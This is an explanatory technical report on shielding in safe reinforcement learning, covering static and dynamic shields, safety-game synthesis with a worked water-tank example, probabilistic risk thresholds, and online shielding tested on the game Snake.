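# Static and dynamic shielding in reinforcement learning: safety with and without a model of the system

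## What a shield is, and the two questions that separate static from dynamic

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent uses its experience to look for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

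A shield is a separate component that limits the agent to actions the shield classifies as safe, or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on enforcing safety rules on a running system, and applied it to a system that is still learning. The shield enforces the safety rule while the agent pursues reward. Ideally, the shield also has minimal interference, meaning it blocks an action only when the available model gives a reason to.

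### Why exploration produces unsafe actions

An agent that does not yet know what its actions do has to try them. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, which *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments. With probability ε the agent takes a random action, regardless of danger, and otherwise it takes the action its policy currently rates best. If ε is 0.1 and an agent at the edge of a cliff has four possible moves, one of them over the edge, the random choice alone sends it over in one visit out of forty on average.

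Punishing the agent for a fall cannot prevent the first fall, because the punishment comes afterwards, and it may not prevent later ones either. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent may still choose an unsafe action after it has stopped exploring and only follows its best current knowledge. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the learner needs outside knowledge to avoid every undesirable state during exploration, and shielding is a way to use that knowledge.

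### The model, the safety rule and the abstraction

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In symbols it is

M = (S, A, s₀, T),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action these probabilities add up to one. The overview by Koenighofer and colleagues uses a delivery drone on a grid as its example. The states are the cells, the actions are the four compass directions, and a southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into cell 5B, where there is a building.

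Often only part of this model matters, or only part of it is available. The transition graph lists which next states are possible and drops the probabilities:

T_U(s, a) = { s′ ∈ S : T(s, a, s′) > 0 }.

For the drone that flies north from 4A, the graph shows that it can end up in 4B or 5B, but not how often the wind blows. This is enough for a designer who wants the drone never to crash, because that rule excludes every possible crash, however rare. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows the graph but not the probabilities, which they call much more realistic than knowing both. The assumption is still strong, because it requires that nothing outside the listed outcomes can happen.

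A safety specification is a rule that something bad must never happen, or may happen with at most a stated probability. In its simplest form it is a set of safe states φ ⊆ S, and

a run s₀a₀s₁a₁… is safe if sᵢ ∈ φ for every i.

Some rules need a memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. An automaton, a small machine with its own states, can keep track of the seconds, and the designer adds its states to those of the model, so that the rule again becomes a set of states to avoid. The probabilistic form reads

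Pr(s₀ ⊨ ◇B) ≤ ν,

which means that from the starting state the probability of ever reaching the bad states B is at most ν. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain why anyone would accept the weaker rule: if every action with a tiny chance of disaster counts as unsafe, the shield may block most of what the agent could do.

An abstraction is a simplified model that keeps what matters for safety and allows every behaviour the real system can show. Write f for a function that gives each state a coarse label, and L(M̂) for the sequences of labels and actions that the abstraction M̂ permits. The requirement is then

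(f(s₀), a₀)(f(s₁), a₁)… ∈ L(M̂) for every run of M.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Those bounds are enough to reason about overflow. The agent can learn the unknown relationship between the water level and the heater's energy use, because it does not affect safety.

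If an abstraction permits behaviour that never occurs, the shield blocks some harmless actions. Leaving out behaviour that does occur is more serious, because the guarantee then fails. The overview by Koenighofer and colleagues states that a shield will not protect against a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless.

Brorholt and colleagues write a shield as a function ∇ : S → 2^A, which assigns to each state the set of actions the agent may take there. Working out that set requires looking ahead. In the drone example, cell 4A is empty, so a shield that checked only the next cell would let the drone enter it. From there, the wind can blow the drone into a building whether it flies north or east.

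### Before the agent or after it

Designers can put a shield at either of two points in the loop between agent and environment. In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. In post-shielding, which they call post-posed shielding, the shield comes after the agent. It checks the action the agent has picked, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one.

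The choice between pre-shielding and post-shielding is mostly practical. Pre-shielding is simple for learning algorithms that have "masked" versions, which accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Koenighofer and colleagues name two widely used examples, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. Pre-shielding can be difficult to add to an algorithm that has no masked version. Post-shielding works with almost anything, including a finished policy that no longer learns, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

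Post-shielding does muddle the lesson that the agent takes from each step. Say the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and a reward arrives. The reward belongs to braking, and the overview advises designers to credit it there. That leaves open what the agent should conclude about accelerating. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two answers:

- The agent can record a punishment for the rejected action, and so learn that the action is bad without ever having carried it out.
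- The agent can credit the rejected action with the reward that the substitute earned. It may then go on proposing the unsafe action indefinitely, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, since even the punished agent may learn a policy that contains unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions instead of a single one, so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe action and interfere less with the agent's choices.

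The two positions are formally nearly interchangeable. Heck and colleagues turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. They turn a pre-shield into a post-shield by letting through every choice on the pre-shield's list and replacing any other choice with a safe one. So you can't tell from a shield's position whether it is static or dynamic.

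*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) and *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead use "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding after deployment. From here on, both terms refer only to the shield's position.

### What the designer knows, and when the computation runs

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield before learning begins, from an abstraction that the designer supplies. This design involves two separate questions: what the designer knows about the system beforehand, and when the computer works out which actions are safe. A known model and an early computation go together in this classic case, but they don't have to.

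Online shielding also uses a known model, but does the computation while the agent is running. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) starts from a map of the area and a model of how likely every other moving agent is to make each of its possible next moves. Analysing all combinations of states and actions in advance would take too long, because the computation time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method therefore analyses only the near future, while the agent is on its way to its next decision. For example, a service robot travelling down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the computer can check the options there in the meantime. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same scheme.

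Both papers recommend the method for large, changing or unknown environments. "Unknown" needs qualifying, because the 2020 method cannot calculate a risk without behaviour models of the other agents. Someone may well derive those models from observation, but computing the shield later does not supply them.

Robust shielding instead computes the shield before training, without a known model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) assume that the transition probabilities are unknown but that sampled transitions are available from earlier runs or a simulator. They use the samples to derive a set of plausible probabilities for each action, then compute the shield from those sets.

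In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) present a method that infers an approximate model of the system from the agent's experience during training and rebuilds the shield at regular intervals.

| When the computer works out the shield | From a known model | From data or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts to learn | Shielding from an abstraction (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Robust shielding from sampled transitions (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) |
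| While the agent acts | Online shielding (Könighofer and colleagues) | Dynamic shielding from the agent's own experience (Waga and colleagues) |

The safety guarantee a shield can offer depends on what the designer knows beforehand. A correct model can support a guarantee from the agent's first action. Sampled data can support one that holds with a stated confidence, but part of the danger then moves to the earlier stage of collecting the samples. Brorholt and colleagues object to gathering training data first and shielding afterwards for this reason, though an accurate simulator avoids the problem. An agent that has only its own experience begins with no record of harm. The shield of Waga and colleagues deliberately permits actions that the agent has not yet tried, since blocking them would stop the exploration that learning requires. They claim only a significant drop in the number of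 undesired events during training.

The timing of a shield's computation affects both the resources it needs and the agent's learning. A complete shield computed in advance can take a lot of memory, while one computed at runtime has to be ready before the agent's next decision. According to the journal version of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learning algorithms that converge on an MDP also converge with a shield in place, as long as the shield's restrictions and corrections stay fixed. Revising the shield during training changes the problem the agent is solving, so the convergence argument no longer applies as it stands.

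In practice, knowledge of the system comes in degrees, although the table presents it as yes or no. Brorholt and colleagues' method belongs between the two columns because the designer supplies the transition graph and the computer estimates the probabilities during training.

### Other uses of "dynamic", "adaptive" and "online"

The literature uses "dynamic shield" to mean several different things. Corsi and colleagues use it for a shield whose safety rule changes during operation. Their robot discovers obstacles as it moves through unfamiliar terrain, but the model of how the robot itself moves is known throughout. They compute one small shield in advance for each elementary rule, and combine the relevant ones whenever a new set of rules applies. In their experiments, computing a new shield from scratch each time was up to five times slower. Anand and colleagues work with a known transition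 graph, and let the user add rules during operation or adjust how strongly the shield pushes the agent towards its required goals.

The word "dynamic" reliably means only that something about the shield changes. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) mentions dynamic shields that merge with the shields of nearby agents. The journal version of the overview uses "dynamic adaptation" for a shield whose permitted level of risk rises or falls with the agent's performance.

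"Adaptive" is not much more precise. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), the computer keeps re-estimating the model from observations and periodically replaces the shield. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the bounds on unknown quantities improve at run time and the safety condition cannot change, which is the opposite of Corsi and colleagues' arrangement. Brorholt and colleagues contrast their "adaptive" shield with the usual "static" one. Heck and colleagues call a shield "online" if it grows more permissive during execution and "offline" if it is built from a log file, and they assume the MDP is known in both cases.

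In this report, a static shield exists before learning starts and does not change afterwards. The underlying model may be written by a designer or estimated from data by an algorithm, so robust shielding counts as static. A dynamic shield is built or revised during learning from what the agent observes. The methods of Waga and colleagues and of Brorholt and colleagues are both dynamic in this sense, although Brorholt and colleagues prefer the term "adaptive". "Online shielding" keeps its meaning from the 2020 paper, a calculation at run time from a supplied model. It is neither static, because the shield is not computed before learning starts, nor dynamic, because the agent's experience does not change the model. "Prior knowledge" means anything relevant to safety that the designer knows before the agent's first action, from a single action known to be safe to a full model.

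## Building a shield offline from a known model

The classic static shield comes from solving a game before the agent takes its first action. Alshiekh and colleagues take the technique from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that derives a controller from a logical description of what a system must and must not do. They use it because a shield has to block actions that lead to unavoidable harm later. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield has to exclude every state from which it would be too late to brake.

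The computation needs only the safety specification and the abstraction, not the reward.

### Turning the rule and the abstraction into a game

The designer can write the specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The hot water tank from the previous section has to satisfy four formulas:

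G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The tank must not run dry or overflow, and whenever the valve changes position, it must keep the new position for three seconds to limit wear.

Existing algorithms translate such formulas into a specification automaton. At each step, the automaton reads the label l of the environment's current state and the agent's action a, then updates its own state. It enters an error state if the sequence of labels and actions violates the formula.

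The abstraction automaton reads the same labels and actions, but it enters its error state when the environment could not have produced the sequence. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 litres flow out, so the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second. When the valve is closed, the level falls by 0 to 1 litres a second. A jump of five litres in one second would therefore put the automaton into its error state.

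The computer then combines the two automata into a safety game, in which the agent tries to stay safe against every move the model allows the environment. A state of the game is a pair g = (q, q̂), where q is the state of the specification automaton and q̂ that of the abstraction automaton. In each round the environment picks a label l, the agent answers with an action a, and both automata move:

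δ(g, l, a) = (δₛ(q, l, a), δₘ(q̂, l, a)).

The agent loses if the specification automaton enters its error state before the abstraction automaton enters its own. If the abstraction automaton fails first, the agent wins, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. The game treats chance as an opponent to cover every outcome the abstraction permits, even if there is no real adversary.

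### Computing the winning region

The winning region W is the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever. To find it, the computer works backwards from defeat:

D₀ = the states in which the agent has already lost

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { g : for some label l, every action a gives δ(g, l, a) ∈ Dᵢ }.

Each round adds to the losing set the states in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent with only losing replies. The game has finitely many states, so eventually a round adds nothing and the set has reached a fixed point. Every state outside this final set belongs to W. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

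The shield then allows the actions that keep the game inside the winning region:

∇(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

This check only needs to look one step ahead because, from any state in W and for any label that comes next, at least one action leads to another state in W. A post-shield uses the same test. It lets the agent's action through if the next state lies in W, and otherwise substitutes a fixed action that passes the test.

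### The water tank in full

The tank's specification automaton distinguishes levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The shield has to keep the level in the middle band.

Suppose that the valve is closed and the agent wants to open it at level x. The valve then has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level reaches x + 6. The agent can open the valve safely only if

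x + 6 ≤ 99, so x ≤ 93.

Closing the valve also commits the agent for three seconds. In the worst case 1 litre flows out each second, which brings the level down to x − 3. Closing is safe only if

x − 3 ≥ 1, so x ≥ 4.

These are the limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report: the shield blocks opening above level 93 and closing below level 4.

The derivation must also show that the agent can continue safely after the three seconds. At level 99 it can close the valve, which stops the level from rising. At level 1 it can open the valve, which stops the level from falling, because the inflow is at least 1 litre and the outflow is at most 1 litre. If the designer knew only that the inflow was at least half a litre, the tank could lose water even with the valve open. The environment player could then drain it from any level, so the winning region would be empty.

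The backward computation arrives at the same limits. In whole litres, it runs as follows:

- The first round finds the states in which the valve has been open for one or two seconds and the level is 98 or 99. The valve must stay open for at least another second, and two more litres may come in. The round also finds level 1 with the valve closed for one or two seconds.
- The second round adds levels 96 and 97 with the valve open for one second, because the next second can bring the level to 98 or 99 with one compulsory second still to go. It also adds level 2 with the valve closed for one second.
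- The third round adds nothing.

If the agent opens the valve at level 94, the level can reach 96 a second later, and the valve must stay open for two more seconds. That state is outside the winning region, so the shield removes the action. The limits apply to switching the valve. If it has already been open for three seconds, it may stay open up to level 97, because the agent can still close it at 99.

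The full game has 602 states, counting all the agent's losing states as one and all the states in which the abstraction has failed as another. The other 600 would correspond to six valve timings (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds) at each of a hundred levels. Most of the states are winning. Alshiekh and colleagues point to one where closing the valve might turn out well if the level held steady for a second. The shield still blocks the action, because the abstraction also allows the level to fall.

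### Why the shield is correct, and why it blocks no more than it must

Correctness follows by induction. The game starts in the winning region. Whenever it is there, for every label the environment can produce, at least one action keeps it there, so the shield always has an action to offer. The shield allows only such actions, so the game never leaves the region. The specification automaton can therefore reach its error state only after the abstraction automaton has reached its own. A valid abstraction allows every behaviour the real system can show, so the abstraction automaton never reaches its error state in the real system, and the agent never breaks the rule.

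The shield interferes minimally because every action it blocks would be unsafe in some environment that fits the abstraction. Suppose it blocks action a after some history. It does so only because the environment player could then force a violation using moves that the abstraction permits. Now consider an MDP in which every next step that the abstraction permits is equally likely. This MDP fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, so it could be the real environment for all the designer knows. A violation of a safety rule takes a finite number of steps, each with positive probability in this MDP, so taking a would create some chance of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Therefore, no shield that is correct for every environment matching the abstraction could allow a.

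The shield is therefore correct only if the abstraction is valid. It is minimally interfering only relative to the information in the abstraction, however coarse that is. If the designer of the water tank knew only that the inflow was at most 3 litres a second, the limit for opening would drop from 93 to 90. The shield would then block more harmless actions but still count as minimally interfering.

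The shield's decisions can depend on its own state, such as how long the valve has been open, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent observe the shield's state alongside the environment's. The convergence result from the previous section relies on this, because the environment and shield together then form an ordinary MDP.

### What the original experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learning in four kinds of environment, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, or a neural-network version of it.

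| Environment | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 9 × 9 cells with four bombs | Don't crash; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Grid of 15 × 9 cells with a moving opponent | Don't crash into the walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
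| Car driving around a block | Don't hit a wall | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers | Not reported | No violations with the shield, and no change in performance |
| Water tank | The four formulas above | Under 1 second | Both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

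In the grid worlds, the agent had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Some versions of the agent submitted a ranking of three actions. When the shield rejected all three, the agent could update its estimates for four actions in one step, which helps explain the faster learning. On the larger grid, only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Training with large penalties instead of a shield worked less well, and on the smaller grid the agent trained this way never reached the maximum reward.

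The car experiment shows how coarse an abstraction can be. The car moved 3 pixels per step through a 480-by-480-pixel square, and its neural network received the exact position and heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

The shield had good information in these experiments. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the agent saw only the screen. The results support the claim that shielding need not slow learning, but they do not show how hard it is to obtain a sound abstraction, which the paper names as the method's main downside.

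### Allowing a small risk

If a sensor can fail at any moment and a failure can cause a crash, the winning region of a safety game may be empty. If it is, the designer has to use the probabilistic form of the safety rule.

The basic quantity is the largest probability of staying safe for h steps. Let φ be the set of safe states, as before. The computer starts with

P₀(s) = 1 if s ∈ φ, and 0 otherwise.

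For longer horizons it averages over the possible next states and assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from there on:

Pₕ(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · Pₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

Pₕ(s) = maxₐ Pₕ(s, a) if s ∈ φ, and 0 otherwise.

Pₕ(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe for h steps if the agent takes action a now. The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

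Brorholt and colleagues turn this number into a shield with two parameters, θ and κ. They build on a method that Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed for learning from a fixed dataset. Both groups estimate the probabilities from data, but the rule itself works equally well with known ones. Normally the shield allows

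∇_θ(s) = { a : Pₕ(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ }.

If θ is 0.1 and three actions have safety probabilities of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.80, the shield blocks the last one. Bad luck can still carry the agent into a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then allows every action within κ of the safest:

∇_κ(s) = { a : Pₕ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ′ Pₕ(s, a′) − κ }.

If three actions have probabilities of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.60 of staying safe and κ = 0.05, the agent may choose between the first two. If κ is zero, it may choose only the safest action, or any of the actions tied for safest.

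If θ is zero and the horizon is unlimited, the threshold rule allows the same actions as a safety game played on the transition graph. If θ is above zero, the horizon is usually finite, because an event with a small constant chance at every step will eventually happen with probability one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon.

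In a demonstration from the same overview, a drone has to deliver a package past some buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. The shields assessed risk over the next 20 steps, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With the zero-risk shield, the drone learned to fly all the way around the buildings. With the other two, it flew between them, staying slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone did. The drone also learned faster and earned more reward with these two shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, although stricter thresholds produced fewer violations.

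### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

The threshold rule is based on how safe the agent can be from now on and leaves out risks the agent has already taken and survived. Galesloot and colleagues, like Brorholt and colleagues, accept this omission to keep the computation tractable.

A small MDP from Heck and colleagues shows the consequence. The agent passes through three states in turn. In each of the first two, it can choose between a harmless action and one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. In the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. Suppose the designer sets θ to 0.2, wanting a total probability of disaster of at most 0.2.

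In the first state, the risky action followed by the safest possible behaviour gives

0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19,

so the shield allows it. If the agent survives and reaches the second state, the calculation for the next risky action is the same, and the shield allows that one too. An agent that takes both has a total risk of

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The gap widens with longer tasks. Suppose an agent takes a 5% risk of an accident at each of 20 steps and could have avoided all further risk after any of them. Every step satisfies a threshold of θ = 0.05, but the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

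Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer has promised. An agent gains nothing from being punished for a risk it has already survived, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favors the forward-looking rule partly for that reason. The overview also describes shields that count past risks as conservative and hard to compute. But a company that promises at most one failed delivery in five needs a limit on the total risk, which the threshold rule does not provide.

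### No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A natural remedy is to give the shield a memory. Heck and colleagues let it see the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose each earlier action, and ask for two properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** if the agent's policy already meets that limit, the shield leaves it unchanged.

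The classic shield has both properties when ν = 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield has both.

The proof needs five states. From the start, the agent moves to state s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. Both states offer one action that leads to the bad state and one that leads to a safe end state. Let ν be 0.5. A policy that chooses the bad action in only one of the two states has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but choosing it in both raises the risk to 1.

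Now suppose that some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and that the agent arrives in s₁ and proposes the bad action.

If the shield blocks the proposed action, it also blocks an agent that would have behaved well in s₂. That agent's policy has a risk of 0.5, so the shield should not have interfered. But the shield cannot distinguish this agent from one that would have behaved badly in s₂, because both have the same history and propose the same action. The shield is therefore not maximally permissive.

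If the shield allows the bad action in s₁, it must block the bad action in s₂, because otherwise it would allow a policy that chooses both, which has a risk of 1. But then it also interferes with an agent that takes the bad action only in s₂, even though that agent's risk is only 0.5. So the shield is again not maximally permissive, which completes the proof.

A small change adapts the example to other thresholds ν. From the start, the system moves to s₁ and s₂ with probability x each, directly to the bad state with probability ν − x, and otherwise to safety, where x is at most both ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. One bad choice then gives a total risk of exactly ν, and two give ν + x.

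Limiting a total probability is difficult because it depends on every possible run, and a shield observes only the actual one. This difficulty disappears when ν = 0, because no branch may carry any risk, so the shield can check each branch separately.

### Shields that settle for less

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one property. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. The shield starts with a budget equal to ν minus the lowest achievable risk. Each choice reduces this budget by the extra risk it adds, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. (Later sections use "optimistic shield" differently, for a shield that assumes the best case among several possible models.)

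In the three-state example, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09 and the second would use 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. In the example from the proof, however, the bad action uses 0.5 in either state, which is the whole budget. The shield allows it on both branches, and the total risk is 1.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unvisited branches. It is always safe, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as the classic shield.

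Between the two are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any other policy. In the example from the proof, one saturated shield allows the bad action only in s₁ and another allows it only in s₂. Neither is better, so Heck and colleagues choose between saturated shields based on the agent's past behaviour. Their method starts from the classic shield and goes through the choices the agent has tried to make. It permits each one if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still has a risk of at most ν.

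The computer can do this from a log file or between training episodes, but it must not update the shield during an episode. If it did, the shield would let an agent that reached s₁ take the bad action there, and on another run it would let an agent that reached s₂ take it there too. The procedure as a whole would be unsafe even though every version of the shield was safe.

The tests of the shields used four models with up to 87,000 states. In one model, a drone that chose actions only to maximize reward had a 24% risk of disaster without a shield, above the 20% limit. The classic shield removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the drone's actions. A shield that limited the added risk of each step allowed every action, so the risk stayed at 24%. The shield built from a log file allowed 66% of the actions at a risk of 20%, and the one updated between episodes allowed 54% at a risk of 16%.

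The gap was larger in a power-management model. With a risk limit of 1%, the step-by-step shield left the agent's risk at 48%. The log-file shield met the limit and allowed 79% of the actions, though the classic shield already allowed 77%. The new shields also need more resources. On the drone model, the shield updated between episodes used about 430 MB of extra memory, while the classic shield used less than 2 MB. It handled roughly 700 queries a second, compared with 2,700 for the classic shield.

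### Tools that automate the work

For years, designers who wanted a shield had to write the model in a specialist language, run a separate program and connect its output to the learning code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that automates most of these steps. TempestPy builds on Tempest, a program that synthesizes shields using the model checker Storm. A model checker calculates whether a model satisfies a logical formula, or the probability that it does.

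The user begins with a model in the PRISM language, a standard notation for probabilistic systems, and a safety property such as "minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps". TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The user then sets a threshold, such as 0.05, which the library uses to classify each action as safe or unsafe. If a state has no safe action, the shield allows only the least risky ones, which corresponds to κ = 0.

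The user applies the shield by wrapping the training environment in a few lines of code. The wrappers work with Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and environments. One wrapper adds a pre-shield and the other a post-shield. The user must also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

Building the model is still the hardest part. Pranger and Könighofer automate it for one family of environments, MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving characters to a popular library of grid worlds. The software generates the PRISM model directly from the environment, so the two match by construction and no translation function is needed. It treats any other characters as adversaries and calculates the worst case.

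The workflow was demonstrated in two environments, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping north or south. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second environment, the agent has to avoid a patrolling opponent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it.

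Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. For thresholds above zero, this guarantee covers the risk of each action when the agent takes it. The three-state example with a total risk of 0.271 would pass a TempestPy shield with a threshold of 0.2, because the library does not count past risks either. Tempest also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states in compressed form.

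## When a known model is too large, changes or is wrong

A shield computed once before learning starts is practical only if the computer can analyse the whole model. It also relies on the safety rule and the environment staying as the designer described them.

### Why the full computation grows so quickly

The graph of a safety game grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes, and so does the time needed to solve the game. If one robot can stand in any of 100 places, the model needs 100 states. With four robots, it needs a state for every combination of places, or 100⁴ = 100 million states, and a fifth robot multiplies that by 100. Likewise, a machine with three controls, each with ten settings, has 1,000 possible actions in every state.

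The designer can shrink the model with a coarser abstraction, but *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* warns that the resulting shield may block so many actions that the agent cannot find its best policy. Online shielding keeps the detail but covers only the states the agent could soon reach.

### Analysing only the next decision

Besides the map and the behaviour models of the other agents, online shielding needs a list of the tasks available at each junction, such as going down a particular corridor. Könighofer and colleagues use these as follows:

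1. When the agent commits to a task that takes n steps, the computer takes the resulting state as its starting point.
2. It lists every state the system could reach in the next n + h steps, where h is the horizon. During the first n steps, only the other agents have choices to make.
3. For each task t that the agent could choose at the next junction, it calculates val(t), the lowest achievable probability of a violation within those steps.
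4. The shield allows t if δ · val(t) ≤ min val(t′), where the minimum covers all the available tasks and δ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose three corridors carry collision risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, and δ is 0.5. The shield allows risks up to 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so it blocks only the third corridor. It never blocks the safest task, so the agent always has a task available. If one corridor carries no risk, the right-hand side is zero, and the shield blocks every corridor with any risk unless δ is also zero. A designer who finds this too restrictive can instead use the fixed threshold of the previous section, with κ = 0.

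The calculation has to average over everything the other agents might do before the agent arrives. If one of them makes its choice early, the computer can restart the calculation from the new state and reuse most of the earlier work.

### Timings and results from the game Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors, collects apples and tries not to crash. The model has to record the position of both bodies. A body can bend at every crossing it covers, so the number of configurations grows exponentially with the snakes' length.

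The researchers timed 200 shield computations for each setting. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation finished within a second. With a horizon of 20, computations took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. Near 30 steps, the average rose above 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes, because computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes made little difference. Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield for a similar problem that took about six hours to compute with a horizon of only 10.

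With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a game to a collision during training. In 100 games after training, it won 96 with the shield still in place, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

The 2022 paper adds a less encouraging result. It trained neural-network agents in several ways, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The following figures are for an agent rewarded for taking risks to cut off its opponent:

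| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

Agents that had trained with a shield did worse than the others once the shield was removed, even if they had received a penalty for every blocked action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this is because the penalties fall on actions that could lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent may find it hard to connect them with the crash. With a shield in place, the four agents performed about equally well. An engineer who trains an agent with an online shield therefore has to keep computing the shield after training.

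### If the analysis is late

Online shielding has no upper limit on its computation time, so the agent may reach its next decision before the analysis is finished. The 2022 paper restricts the method to settings where the agent can wait or do something else until the results are ready. It recommends that the average time between decisions be longer than the average analysis time. The method probably won't work if the agent has to decide at every step, because there is almost no time between decisions and the number of future states grows very quickly.

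Waiting must itself be safe. A factory robot can usually stop in a corridor, although a second robot may be coming the other way, and a plane in flight cannot stop at all.

The limited horizon is a second weakness, because an action can look safe for 15 steps and still lead to a place where every option is dangerous. The paper recommends a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring junctions, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

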